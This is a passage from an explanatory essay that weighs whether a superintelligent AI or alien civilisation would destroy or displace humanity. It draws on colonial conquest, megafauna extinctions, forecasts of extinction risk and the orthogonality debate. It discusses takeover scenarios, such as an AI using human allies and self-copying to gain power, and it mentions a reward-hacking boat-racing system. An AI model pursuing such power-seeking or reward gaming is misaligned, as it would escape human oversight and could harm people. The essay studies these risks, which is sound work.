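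| Aztec empire | Gold, tribute and labour | About two years | Spain conquered it, and most people died over the next century |
| Aboriginal Tasmania | Land | Almost none | Nearly everyone died |
| Moriori | Land and labour | Almost none | Invaders killed or enslaved almost everyone |

### Cook and his instructions

The stronger side's good intentions often made little difference. The Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, proposed James Cook's 1768 voyage to the Pacific to observe Venus crossing the sun. In advice reproduced in the National Library of Australia's *Hints offered to the consideration of Captain Cook*, the society's president, Lord Morton, told Cook to treat native peoples with patience, called them the legal owners of their lands, and wrote that "No European Nation has a right to occupy any part of their country" without their consent.

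The Admiralty, which ran the navy and provided Cook's ship, also gave him sealed orders to look for a southern continent and take possession of useful places for the king. In August 1770 he claimed the whole east coast of Australia, and 18 years later Britain founded a colony there. In Live Science's *First contact with aliens could easily end in genocide, scholars warn* (2023), Indigenous studies scholars use the voyage as a warning to scientists who search for extraterrestrial life. They argue that explorers are rarely independent of whoever pays for them.

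The Admiralty's orders partly matched Morton's advice. Under the full text, in the National Library of Australia's *James Cook's secret instructions*, Cook was to take possession of places on the continent "with the Consent of the Natives". Consent goes unmentioned only in a later passage, on claiming islands that Europeans had not yet discovered. So both sponsors had put the safeguard in writing, and Cook ignored it. The Admiralty gained territory from his claim, and the people whose consent he needed could neither read the orders nor complain to anyone who would punish him.

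### What made the difference?

The size of the gap in power mattered, but it didn't decide the outcome by itself. Ethiopia beat Italy when its soldiers had modern rifles and lost later, when Italy used aircraft and gas. But the Moriori, who refused to fight, were ruined even though the gap was small, while Japan survived a large one.

Japan's leaders had time to study the foreigners, buy their weapons and argue about what to do. The Aztecs had about two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital, and they learned much of what they knew about Spanish methods too late. If AI systems improve over decades, people may be able to adapt as Japan did, but a jump in ability over a few months would leave them closer to the Aztecs' position.

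The outcome also depended heavily on what the stronger side wanted. Settlers who wanted land had a reason to remove the people on it, while traders needed those people as customers and suppliers. The Normans, whom some writers on AI use as a model for superintelligence, conquered England in 1066 with a few thousand men. They took the land from English lords but needed English peasants to farm it. Most ordinary people survived under foreign masters, although William the Conqueror's army starved much of the north after a revolt.

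Demand for people's labour protects them only when they are hard to replace. Colonists in Puerto Rico worked the Taíno to death and then imported enslaved Africans to replace them. Machines that can build more machines would be even cheaper replacements for human workers.

Rivalry between strong powers sometimes helped weaker societies. It helped Siam bargain and let Ethiopia buy weapons from several sellers. But in the late nineteenth century it also made European governments hurry to claim African territory before their competitors could. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for these claims, with no African representatives present. This rush, known as the Scramble for Africa, is another popular analogy for superintelligence. It suggests that several powerful AI systems would protect people only if some of the systems gained from keeping people independent, or if people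 had something to offer them.

Moral opposition in the colonising countries tended to come late and to weaken with distance. In 1542 Spain's king issued laws to protect native people from the colonists. Settlers in Peru revolted and killed his viceroy, and the king withdrew one of the most important provisions. In 1830 a British minister warned that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on his government, but by then most of them were dead. Campaigners still got Britain to abolish slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, and they helped force King Leopold of Belgium to give up his murderous private colony in the Congo in 1908. They could do this because voters and taxpayers at home had power over the colonisers, and because they could recognise the victims as people like themselves.

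### How good is the comparison?

Both sides in all these meetings were human, which probably helped the weaker side. Conquerors wanted workers, taxpayers, converts and wives, so they had selfish reasons to keep at least some people alive. They could also have children with the people they conquered. About 43% of Guam's people trace their ancestry to the original Chamorros, and most Mexicans have both Spanish and native ancestors. Over generations, the conquered could gain influence from inside the new society. An AI wouldn't have most of the conquerors' motives for keeping people alive unless someone gave them to it.

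The two sides also competed because both were human. They could eat the same crops and live in the same valleys, so a farmer from Devon wanted the land that a Tasmanian hunted on. An AI could use places where people can't live, such as the deep desert or the moon, but it could take Earth as well, as Soares pointed out when discussing asteroids.

The death tolls from these encounters are a poor guide to the AI case, because germs did so much of the killing and few of the conquerors understood how. An AI has no germs to pass on by accident, although it could make some on purpose. The nearest equivalent to smallpox may be the industrial expansion in Greenblatt's scenario, which would kill people as a by-product. But unlike most of the conquerors, a capable AI would know in advance what its factories would do to the climate, so it would be choosing to let people die.

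The stories of conquest are more useful for understanding who wins. They give real examples of a small group gaining power over millions by making alliances, taking hostages and breaking promises, none of which requires a human body. Cortés needed his native allies throughout because he could not quickly get more Spaniards. An AI that could copy itself might need human allies only at the beginning, so they would later have even less leverage over it than the Tlaxcalans had over Spain.

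These cases don't show how often stronger societies destroy weaker ones, because people remember the catastrophes and nobody has a full list of the meetings that ended in ordinary trade. Dutch merchants, for example, lived on a small artificial island at Nagasaki for more than two centuries, under rules the Japanese set.

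## What does the human effect on other species suggest?

Conquerors and the people they conquered at least belonged to the same species. The spread of humans among other animals is the best-documented meeting between very different kinds of agent, and many writers on AI start their arguments from it.

### The second species argument

Some people hunt gorillas and others guard them, and the gorillas have almost no influence over which group prevails. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term *gorilla problem* for the prospect of people ending up in the same position. He writes that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. In 2015, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees hadn't flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent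 agent would be much better at this than we are.

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, named this the "second species" argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, people will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
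3. AI will be such a species.

The gorillas' position is some evidence that a weaker species loses control, but it doesn't show that the future must then lose most of its value. Ngo fills this gap with premises about the AI systems' goals. He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that we will build AI systems much more intelligent than ourselves, they will pursue large-scale goals on their own, those goals will conflict with ours, and the systems will end up controlling humanity's future. This argument is close to the chain of four claims that any pessimist has to defend, and the comparison with animals mostly serves as an illustration.

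In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to the premise that AI systems would be like a second, more powerful advanced species on Earth, and the conclusion "That's scary." He uses this version when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, and he admits that it is "very far from airtight logic". In his earlier report on power-seeking AI, he gave a reason to doubt the argument: chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice.

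Most of Carlsmith's essay is about what the comparison leaves out. In the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, Craig Foster dives every day to visit a wild octopus until she touches his hand and, later, rides on it. Carlsmith wishes people could meet new minds with Foster's curiosity, but Foster had little to fear from the octopus, unlike Treadwell among the grizzlies. Carlsmith also expects AI systems to be harder to read than an octopus or a bear, because developers train them to seem human and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

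### Is it intelligence that gives humans their power?

AI Impacts lists several objections to the argument. One is that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but haven't dominated them in any obvious sense. If greater intelligence reliably brought dominance, we should see a ranking throughout the animal kingdom, with dolphins and crows near the top, but humans are the one extreme case.

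A defender of the argument could plausibly reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, perhaps the point at which a species can invent tools faster than others can evolve defences. But then the argument rests on a single example, humans, and we can't tell from one example which of our unusual features made the difference.

One possible source of human power over other species is culture. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were fairly rare animals, even though their brains were roughly as large as ours. The main change since then has been the growth of the knowledge people pass on. A modern engineer alone in a forest would struggle to make a decent axe. If human power comes from sharing and storing knowledge, a machine that is merely cleverer than any one person may not be very powerful. This argument is weaker for agents that also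 have a culture to draw on. An extraterrestrial civilisation would have its own, and AI systems already learn from ours.

"Cognitive abilities" is also a very broad term. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but this gives it no power over people. Ngo more carefully refers to the tasks people use to maintain and exert control, which presumably include planning, persuasion and inventing technology.

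AI Impacts' remaining objection is that greater capability doesn't always lead to extinction. For example, powerful countries may control weaker ones without wiping them out. Animals provide many more cases. People have driven some species extinct, displaced others, farmed a few and protected some.

### Extinction and displacement

Over roughly the last 50,000 years, most of the world's largest land animals disappeared. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. The losses included giant ground sloths, many relatives of the elephant and a rhinoceros-sized marsupial. Hardly any mammals weighing between one and nine kilograms died out.

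Researchers have argued for more than 200 years about whether people or climate caused this. The timing is evidence that people did, because the losses came at very different dates in different places, often soon after humans arrived. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* compared the share of large mammals lost in each country or region. Sub-Saharan Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for a very long time, lost at most 13%. Losses were exceptionally high in Australia and the Americas, where our species was the first kind of human to arrive. The history of human settlement alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses, compared with 20% for the best climate-only model. Svenning and colleagues also conclude that people were the main cause, though they accept that this is still controversial.

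The hunters probably didn't intend any of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population of 1,000 mammoths can grow by 3% a year and hunters kill 5%. The population then shrinks by 2% a year, which is too slow for anyone to notice, and after 350 years the number left is

1,000 × 0.98³⁵⁰ ≈ 1

Rabbits would easily survive the same hunting because they breed so fast. The large animals died out because people wanted their meat, because the animals bred slowly, and because those outside Africa and parts of Asia had little experience of humans.

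Many of the species that survived are now much rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the DNA of 139 living species of large animal to reconstruct their past population sizes, and found that 91% had declined. It estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92 to 95% over the past 50,000 years.

The decline has continued. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while the total for people and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans now make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock and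 pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. The wild share is uncertain by a few percentage points, which doesn't change the comparison much.

People mostly displaced these animals by taking land for crops and pasture. Species did better if they lived where people didn't want to farm, or could live off what people left behind, as rats do. Our World in Data also reports that deer and boar make up almost half the weight of wild land mammals, and both cope well with farmland and woods near towns. Being harmless helped very little, because planting wheat displaces antelope even though they pose no threat to people.

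### Farming, and what happened to the horses

Farmed animals are the main exception to the decline. Cattle alone weigh slightly more than all the world's people. Poultry probably weigh more than twice as much as wild birds, although estimates for wild birds differ almost fivefold.

Farming shows that a species can survive in enormous numbers and still fare terribly. People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them at about six weeks old, while their wild ancestors can live for years. Breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Farming also shows how much a stronger party can change the creatures it keeps. The Indian aurochs, a large wild ox, survives only as domestic cattle. Soares had this kind of outcome in mind when he worried that an AI might keep people around and warp them.

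People farmed animals that provided something they wanted and couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere, and that would breed in captivity. Demand for working animals could end within a lifetime. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Tractors worked faster, and a 1943 study in the South found that for some jobs they cut operating expenses per acre by up to half compared with mules. The decline sped up, from 44% in the twenty years to 1940 to 46% in the next ten years and 57% in the eight years after that.

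Horses could pull a plough as well in 1950 as in 1900, but they were replaced because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. The earlier example of the person doing repairs illustrated the same limit to comparative advantage. Feeding horses also took up land. Before 1920, farm horses and mules ate the produce of about 22% of American cropland, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), and working animals in cities and mines ate the produce of another 5%. Once the horses were gone, farmers could use that land to grow something to sell.

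Most of this decline happened without a cull. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered horses and mules for animal food in numbers equal to only 6% of that year's fall in population, though the figure had risen to 49% by 1956. Much of the decline probably happened because farmers bred fewer foals and let their old animals die. The comparison with human workers is less exact here, because people decide for themselves whether to have children. Falling wages would shrink the human population in the same way only if people could no longer afford to live, or if someone else controlled whether they could reproduce.

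People kept some horses because they liked riding them, but never anywhere near 26 million. Similarly, a few humans might keep jobs that other people, or an AI, wanted a human to do.

### Protection

Some wild animals have recovered strongly. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s the number of European bison has grown more than 160-fold, and the number of grey wolves in Europe about 19-fold. They link these recoveries to greater public tolerance. Mountain gorillas have also done better than Russell's example might suggest. About 250 lived in the Virunga mountains of central Africa in the early 1980s, and there are now more than 1,000 mountain gorillas across their whole range, partly because tourists pay large sums to see them.

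People have usually begun protecting animals once they were rich enough to give something up, and have more readily protected animals they found beautiful or could earn money from. This protection also came late. Conservationists rebuilt the European bison from captive animals after hunters had killed the last wild ones in the 1920s, and nobody protected the giant ground sloth before it died out. Protected animals still live under human control. As deer and kangaroos have multiplied, people have called for stricter limits on their numbers.

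People spend a small but not trivial amount on conservation. *Financing nature* estimates that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019, or about 0.15% of everything it produced. UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* uses a broader definition that includes, for example, restoring wetlands to prevent floods. It finds that $220 billion went into such work in 2023, while $7.3 trillion, about 33 times as much, went into activities that harm nature.

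Even the narrower figure is more than a thousand times the millionth of our resources that Christiano guessed people would give to weaker creatures. Yet about 47% of living mammal species weighing ten kilograms or more are at risk of extinction, according to Svenning and colleagues. Saving wild animals would often mean leaving them a lot of good land, which takes a much larger share of our resources than Greenblatt thinks an AI would have to give up to spare us.

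### Turning the record into a forecast

Someone planning a new kitchen might add up the time each job should take and arrive at six weeks. She could instead ask her neighbours how long their kitchens took, hear that most needed four months, and start from that. The second method is called *reference-class forecasting*, and the neighbours' kitchens are the reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that it usually gives more realistic estimates than planning from the details, when both are done with equal skill.

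In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) applies the method to AI that exceeds human abilities generally. He wants a *prior*, an estimate to start from before considering the particular arguments about AI. One of his reference classes is the arrival of a newly dominant species. He estimates what share of other species died out as a result, and uses that share as a prior for the chance that humans will die out.

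His highest figure is 67%, the share of large-animal genera (groups of closely related species) that disappeared after humans arrived. The figure for species is 50%. He also includes invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to a place without being especially clever. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect.

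He then has to decide how unusual humans are. There are eight living species of great ape, including us, and as far as he knows none of the others has caused an extinction. If the right class is great apes, he divides the 50% by eight and gets 6.25%. If it is primates, of which he counts 450 species, he gets about 0.1%. This puts a number on the objection about elephants and beetles. Someone who thinks our kind of intelligence is what makes a species dangerous would keep the 50%, while someone who thinks humans were a fluke would reduce it a lot.

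He must also decide how fast an AI would act. It might change the world as slowly as early humans did, in which case almost nothing would happen in fifty years. Or its progress might depend on how much computation it performs, in which case it could make as much progress in that time as humans have in all of their history. He weights the two possibilities equally. The weighted average over fifty years is 6.7% in the summary of his results, but 8.2% in a later part of the document.

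The table shows this class beside his others, with averages for the first fifty years.

| Reference class | Average chance of extinction or closest equivalent | Highest estimate | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 67% | 6% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0.06% | Not estimated |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening or important | 3.9% | 6.3% | 14% |
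| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.1% | 31% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 59% | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | Not estimated | 20% |

These numbers measure outcomes as different as car recalls and extinctions. The 14% for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms society, which Freitas-Groff uses in place of a share of resources.

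Depending on how he combines the classes, his prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His prior for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%. He concludes that the risk of extinction is too large to dismiss, but that most of the classes don't support a chance above one half.

### How much the choice of class matters

The average for newly dominant species is 6.7%, more than 1,200 times the average for known threats, so the combined estimate is about 6.7% multiplied by the weight given to newly dominant species. Giving the two classes equal weight produces an estimate of about 3.3%, and giving newly dominant species only a tenth of the weight produces about 0.7%. Freitas-Groff gives newly dominant species more weight than any other class because he finds that comparison the most informative.

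The method of averaging also affects the result. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.1% is about 25%. Freitas-Groff also calculates a geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3% because very low estimates count for more. Across all his classes, the ordinary average chance of extinction is about 4% and the geometric one is about 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower.

Inventions show a further difficulty. No invention has yet wiped us out, so the estimate depends on an assumption about what to believe before seeing any cases. With the assumption Freitas-Groff uses, the estimated risk after *n* harmless inventions is

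0.5 / (n + 1)

The risk is about 6% if we count seven broad kinds of threatening invention, and about 0.6% if we count eighty separate inventions. These are close to the top and bottom of his range for inventions, and they differ only because of how finely we divide up past inventions.

Critics call the general problem "reference-class tennis". A pessimist cites the ground sloths, an optimist cites the last fifty alarming technologies that turned out fine, and they end up having the same argument they would have had without these comparisons. Yudkowsky has complained that people also use the outside view to end discussions, by dismissing any detailed argument as the kind that tends to be wrong.

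Freitas-Groff replies that the classes are only a starting point for discussion. He argues that some are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates gives an idea of what range is reasonable. The exercise also shows people what they have to believe to reach a high or low estimate. In particular, people who rely most on what humans did to animals should worry most about AI.

That is a good reason to do the exercise, but not to trust any single number it produces. If we know that a colleague bases her 5% estimate on what happened to ground sloths, we know what to argue with her about. For example, we could ask which animals people would most resemble from the stronger agent's point of view. The answer matters because some groups of animals lost far more species than others. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts 351 mammal species lost since about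 129,000 years ago, roughly 6% of all mammals, while four-fifths of the giant plant-eaters died out.

In some ways people are more like rats than mammoths, because we live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But we breed slowly, occupy a lot of useful land, and, unlike any other animal, could build a rival to the agent. Neanderthals, probably the closest thing our ancestors had to rivals, disappeared within several thousand years of our ancestors' arrival in Europe, for reasons still in dispute.

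Freitas-Groff expects AI, on average, to control between 16% and 26% of the resources people could otherwise use, which is far higher than the chance he gives to human extinction. He regards the gap between these two sets of estimates as his most distinctive result. The record of other species fits this, since many more have declined than have died out. But the share of resources probably understates how much control people would lose. By his figures, humans use about half of the world's land, but they could also clear most of the forest they haven't touched, so the gorillas living there depend on people choosing not to.

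## Do more advanced agents treat weaker ones better?

People began protecting gorillas and bison late in human history, once they were richer and knew more. Optimists expect other agents likewise to treat the weak better as they advance. Some think a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out what is right and do it. Others think aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, so any that last must be peaceful. Still others point to human history, in which moral concern has spread to more people as wealth and power grew.

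### Can a very intelligent agent have terrible aims?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A planner that can find the quickest way to cure a disease can also find the quickest way to spread it, so an agent's skill at planning doesn't determine its goals.

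He also thinks we underestimate how varied minds could be. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. An extraterrestrial would probably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury, its offspring and perhaps its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only aim could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

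Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. For example, an agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often use it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, but this still doesn't tell us how often anyone would build one.

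The disagreement goes back to the eighteenth century. David Hume held that beliefs never lead to action without a desire. If so, an agent could learn every fact and still want only to make paperclips. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational agent would also be moral. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that if Kant is right and intelligence goes along with rationality, machines that rapidly became more intelligent might rapidly become more moral too. He leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain.

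Bostrom doesn't think his thesis depends on Hume. Even if some beliefs move people to act, an agent might have a desire that outweighs them, or might never form them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) adds that Kant's argument would cover only rational agents with conscious goals, while a machine could be extremely good at getting results without having conscious goals.

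### Two meanings of intelligence

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise, that superintelligent AI would be beyond human control, relies on *general* intelligence, which is the broad human kind but more of it. The other premise, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, relies on *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

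Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose only goal is to win. In the standard story, it realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To reach those conclusions, it has to think about the whole world, not only the board. They ask why such an agent would never conclude that some things matter more than Go. People do reach conclusions like this, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides to let the child win.

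Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider such thoughts without accepting them. A more intelligent agent is less likely, for example, to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", the program is right to conclude that nothing matters more than winning.

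Häggström argues that an agent considering a new goal can judge it only by its current goal. So a machine that wants paperclips will nearly always keep that goal, as Omohundro also argued. Häggström gives one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts conservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine then changes its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

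Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. Most people don't seem to have one. Bostrom suggests that one reason we let our values drift is that we don't know precisely what they are. An agent with similarly muddled aims might well revise them, but we would need some further reason to expect the revision to favour us. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that history has vivid examples of people who, despite their general intelligence, threatened large parts of humanity without the kind of self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

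### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Häggström points out that even if this view is right, that wouldn't be enough to make a superintelligent agent behave well. The agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and discovering it would have to make the agent act on it. He calls meeting all three conditions a "tall order" and doubts that they hold, but doesn't rule it out.

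The view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the person who makes them is called *internalism*. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share holding both would be

0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 27%

The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The optimist is therefore relying on a minority view, though the share of philosophers who hold a view isn't the probability that it is right.

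Dung argues that even internalism wouldn't protect us. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers about cruelty and give sensible advice, but feel no reluctance to be cruel. Internalists can accept that she could exist, but they say she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls cruelty wrong. Similarly, an AI could tell us that killing is wrong and then kill us all to make paperclips, and internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it said.

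Intelligence and decency may still go together to some extent in people. In a blog post about his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Two exceptions were the Nobel laureates in physics Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both enthusiastic Nazis. But the scientists who didn't support the Nazis already had human sympathies, so their example doesn't show that intelligence alone produces sympathy.

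The philosopher Peter Railton draws on research into psychopaths to suggest that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, a machine that became generally intelligent might learn both by default. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning doesn't give an agent a reason to care about the answer. He adds that developers can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Bales and colleagues describe a system playing a boat-racing game that steered in circles instead of finishing the race, because it kept earning points that way. Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce much broader abilities.

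Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing. He thinks an intelligence without such values would face far too many possibilities and couldn't tell which were relevant. This is a good reason to expect a useful AI to understand what people care about, but not necessarily to care about it too. The argument also doesn't extend to extraterrestrials, who would not have learned from human writing.

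Even an agent that knew the moral truth and acted on it might be bad for us. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that, if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that only pleasure matters. It would then be right to arrange matter to produce as much pleasure per kilogram as possible, and human brains are a very poor arrangement. He suggests keeping the Milky Way for people and animals and converting the other hundred billion or so galaxies. People might like that compromise, but an agent convinced that only pleasure mattered would have no moral reason to accept it.

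### Do only peaceful civilisations last?

Baum and colleagues suggest that uncooperative civilisations may tend to die out sooner, so one that has lasted long enough to explore the galaxy may have outgrown its aggression. This argument from survival doesn't depend on any moral truth. They connect it with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found any sign of extraterrestrials even though a simple calculation suggests they should be widespread. One proposed answer, which Haqq-Misra and Baum call the Sustainability Solution, is that no civilisation can keep expanding exponentially.

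A rough calculation supports them. If a civilisation's use of resources grew by 1% a year, after 2,550 years it would need

1.01²⁵⁵⁰ ≈ 100 billion

times as much as when it started. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, but it is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could reach most of them in that time. The civilisation would have to slow down or run out.

But a civilisation that expands more slowly can still be ruthless. Baum and colleagues describe a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which spreads as fast as it sustainably can. It would probably use up Earth's resources and destroy us if we got in its way. A civilisation that had collapsed once, recovered and begun expanding again could also be very dangerous.

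We may also have heard nothing from extraterrestrials because intelligent life is extremely rare, or because they are watching us from hiding, as visitors watch animals in a wildlife reserve. If intelligent life is rare, we can't infer anything from the silence about how old civilisations behave.

A civilisation can also survive without being kind. To avoid destroying itself, it needs factions that could ruin one another to get along, but they don't have to get along with anyone weaker. For example, the European governments that met in Berlin in 1884 were trying to avoid fighting each other while they divided up Africa.

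### What contact could do to us

Baum and colleagues sort the possible effects of contact by whether they would benefit or harm humanity. They don't estimate how likely each effect is, and they warn that listing more harmful scenarios than good ones doesn't mean harm is more likely.

| Effect on humanity | What happens | How it helps or harms |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | We detect a distant civilisation | We learn that we are not alone |
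| Beneficial | It cooperates with us | It shares its science, or advice on avoiding catastrophe |
| Beneficial | It attacks and fails | We copy its technology |
| Neutral | We never notice it | It is hiding, too far away or too strange for us to recognise |
| Neutral | We notice it but gain little overall | Its messages are useless, or it needs our help and becomes a nuisance |
| Harmful, on purpose | It attacks, enslaves or eats us | It benefits at our expense |
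| Harmful, on purpose | It destroys us for the sake of others | It thinks the galaxy would be better without us |
| Harmful, by accident | Its germs, wildlife or machines reach Earth | We have no defences against them |
| Harmful, by accident | We receive its messages or learn about its culture | A message damages our computers, or our own culture collapses |

A civilisation that can cross interstellar space probably has easier ways to get food and labour than coming here for ours, so those selfish motives are fairly implausible. But it might want us as converts, customers or entertainment. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane once told the astronomer Carl Sagan that people keep sea lions partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses, and we might have some talent like that without knowing it.

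An unselfish civilisation might harm us because it cared about everyone. The universalist civilisation mentioned earlier, for example, might decide that the resources we use would support more lives without us. A civilisation that valued ecosystems might object to what we are doing to Earth's. Some people already argue that nature would be better off with far fewer humans or none.

A civilisation that wanted as many civilisations as possible in the galaxy would normally want to keep ours. But it might expect us to spread and destroy others, and decide to stop us early because we would be harder to stop later. It could detect our growth from the carbon dioxide building up in our atmosphere. Baum and colleagues suggest that people associate concern for everyone with peace because humans are all fairly similar, so conflict makes nearly all of them less happy. Conflict between humans and a very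 different species may not have that effect.

Good intentions also do little to prevent accidents. A friendly civilisation could lose control of an AI or self-replicating probes, which might reach us long after their makers had died. The risk of disease is harder to judge, because germs from another planet might be devastating here or might be unable to infect us.

### Should we announce ourselves?

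Stephen Hawking warned in a 2010 television series that a visit from extraterrestrials might go as badly for humans as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. The astronomer Martin Ryle had given a similar warning in the 1970s, after scientists in Puerto Rico beamed a message towards a distant star cluster. Hawking was happy for people to listen for alien signals, and in 2015 he helped launch a large new search for them.

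That year a group of scientists and technologists, including Elon Musk, called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. In 2017 METI International, an organisation founded to send such messages, transmitted anyway to a star about 12 light years away. Its president, Douglas Vakoch, argued that any civilisation able to travel here could already pick up our stray radio and television signals. Critics answer that those signals are faint, while a powerful beam aimed at one star is much easier to detect.

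Baum and colleagues recommend that early messages to extraterrestrials contain only simple mathematics. Some messages already sent describe human DNA, and a hostile recipient might use that information to design a biological weapon.

Haqq-Misra, one of Baum's co-authors, argues that it is fundamentally impossible to know the outcome of contact in advance, according to The Planetary Society's *Jacob Haqq Misra*. His case is strong, since nobody has ever observed an extraterrestrial civilisation. The outcome would also depend a lot on how contact happened. David, in *Is humanity prepared for contact with intelligent aliens?*, reports on research by Andreas Anton and colleagues that distinguishes receiving a signal, seeing evidence of technology through a telescope, finding an old probe in the solar system and meeting a spacecraft near Earth. People would have centuries to argue about how to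 respond to a signal from a thousand light years away, but they might have days if they met a spacecraft.

But even though we don't know the outcome, waiting is more reasonable than sending a message, because we can still send one later but can't take one back.

### Has human concern widened with human power?

In 1981 the philosopher Peter Singer described an "expanding circle" of moral concern, which had grown from the family and tribe to the nation and then to humanity. He thought it should also include animals. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800 and is illegal almost everywhere today. People also became much richer and more powerful over that period, so perhaps an agent more powerful than us would have a wider circle of concern than ours.

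Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that attitudes have improved on issues such as slavery, democracy and the treatment of women, but thinks this is weak evidence about the future. We judge the past by modern values, so it would be surprising if history didn't look to us like progress. And several explanations of the change give no reason to expect more of it:

- Liberal values may have spread because of who happened to industrialise first and who won the big wars.
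- They may have spread because they help a modern economy grow, in which case the trend could end once human labour no longer has economic value.
- Trade and diplomacy reward countries and groups for conforming. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government.

Forethought also points out that many of the groups that gained rights campaigned for them by protesting, striking and persuading. Chickens can't campaign. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, so people began mistreating animals in this way, on an enormous scale, during the same century in which so many people gained rights.

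People could at least argue their case to a stronger agent, though a strike would achieve little if it didn't need their work.

### What power does to people

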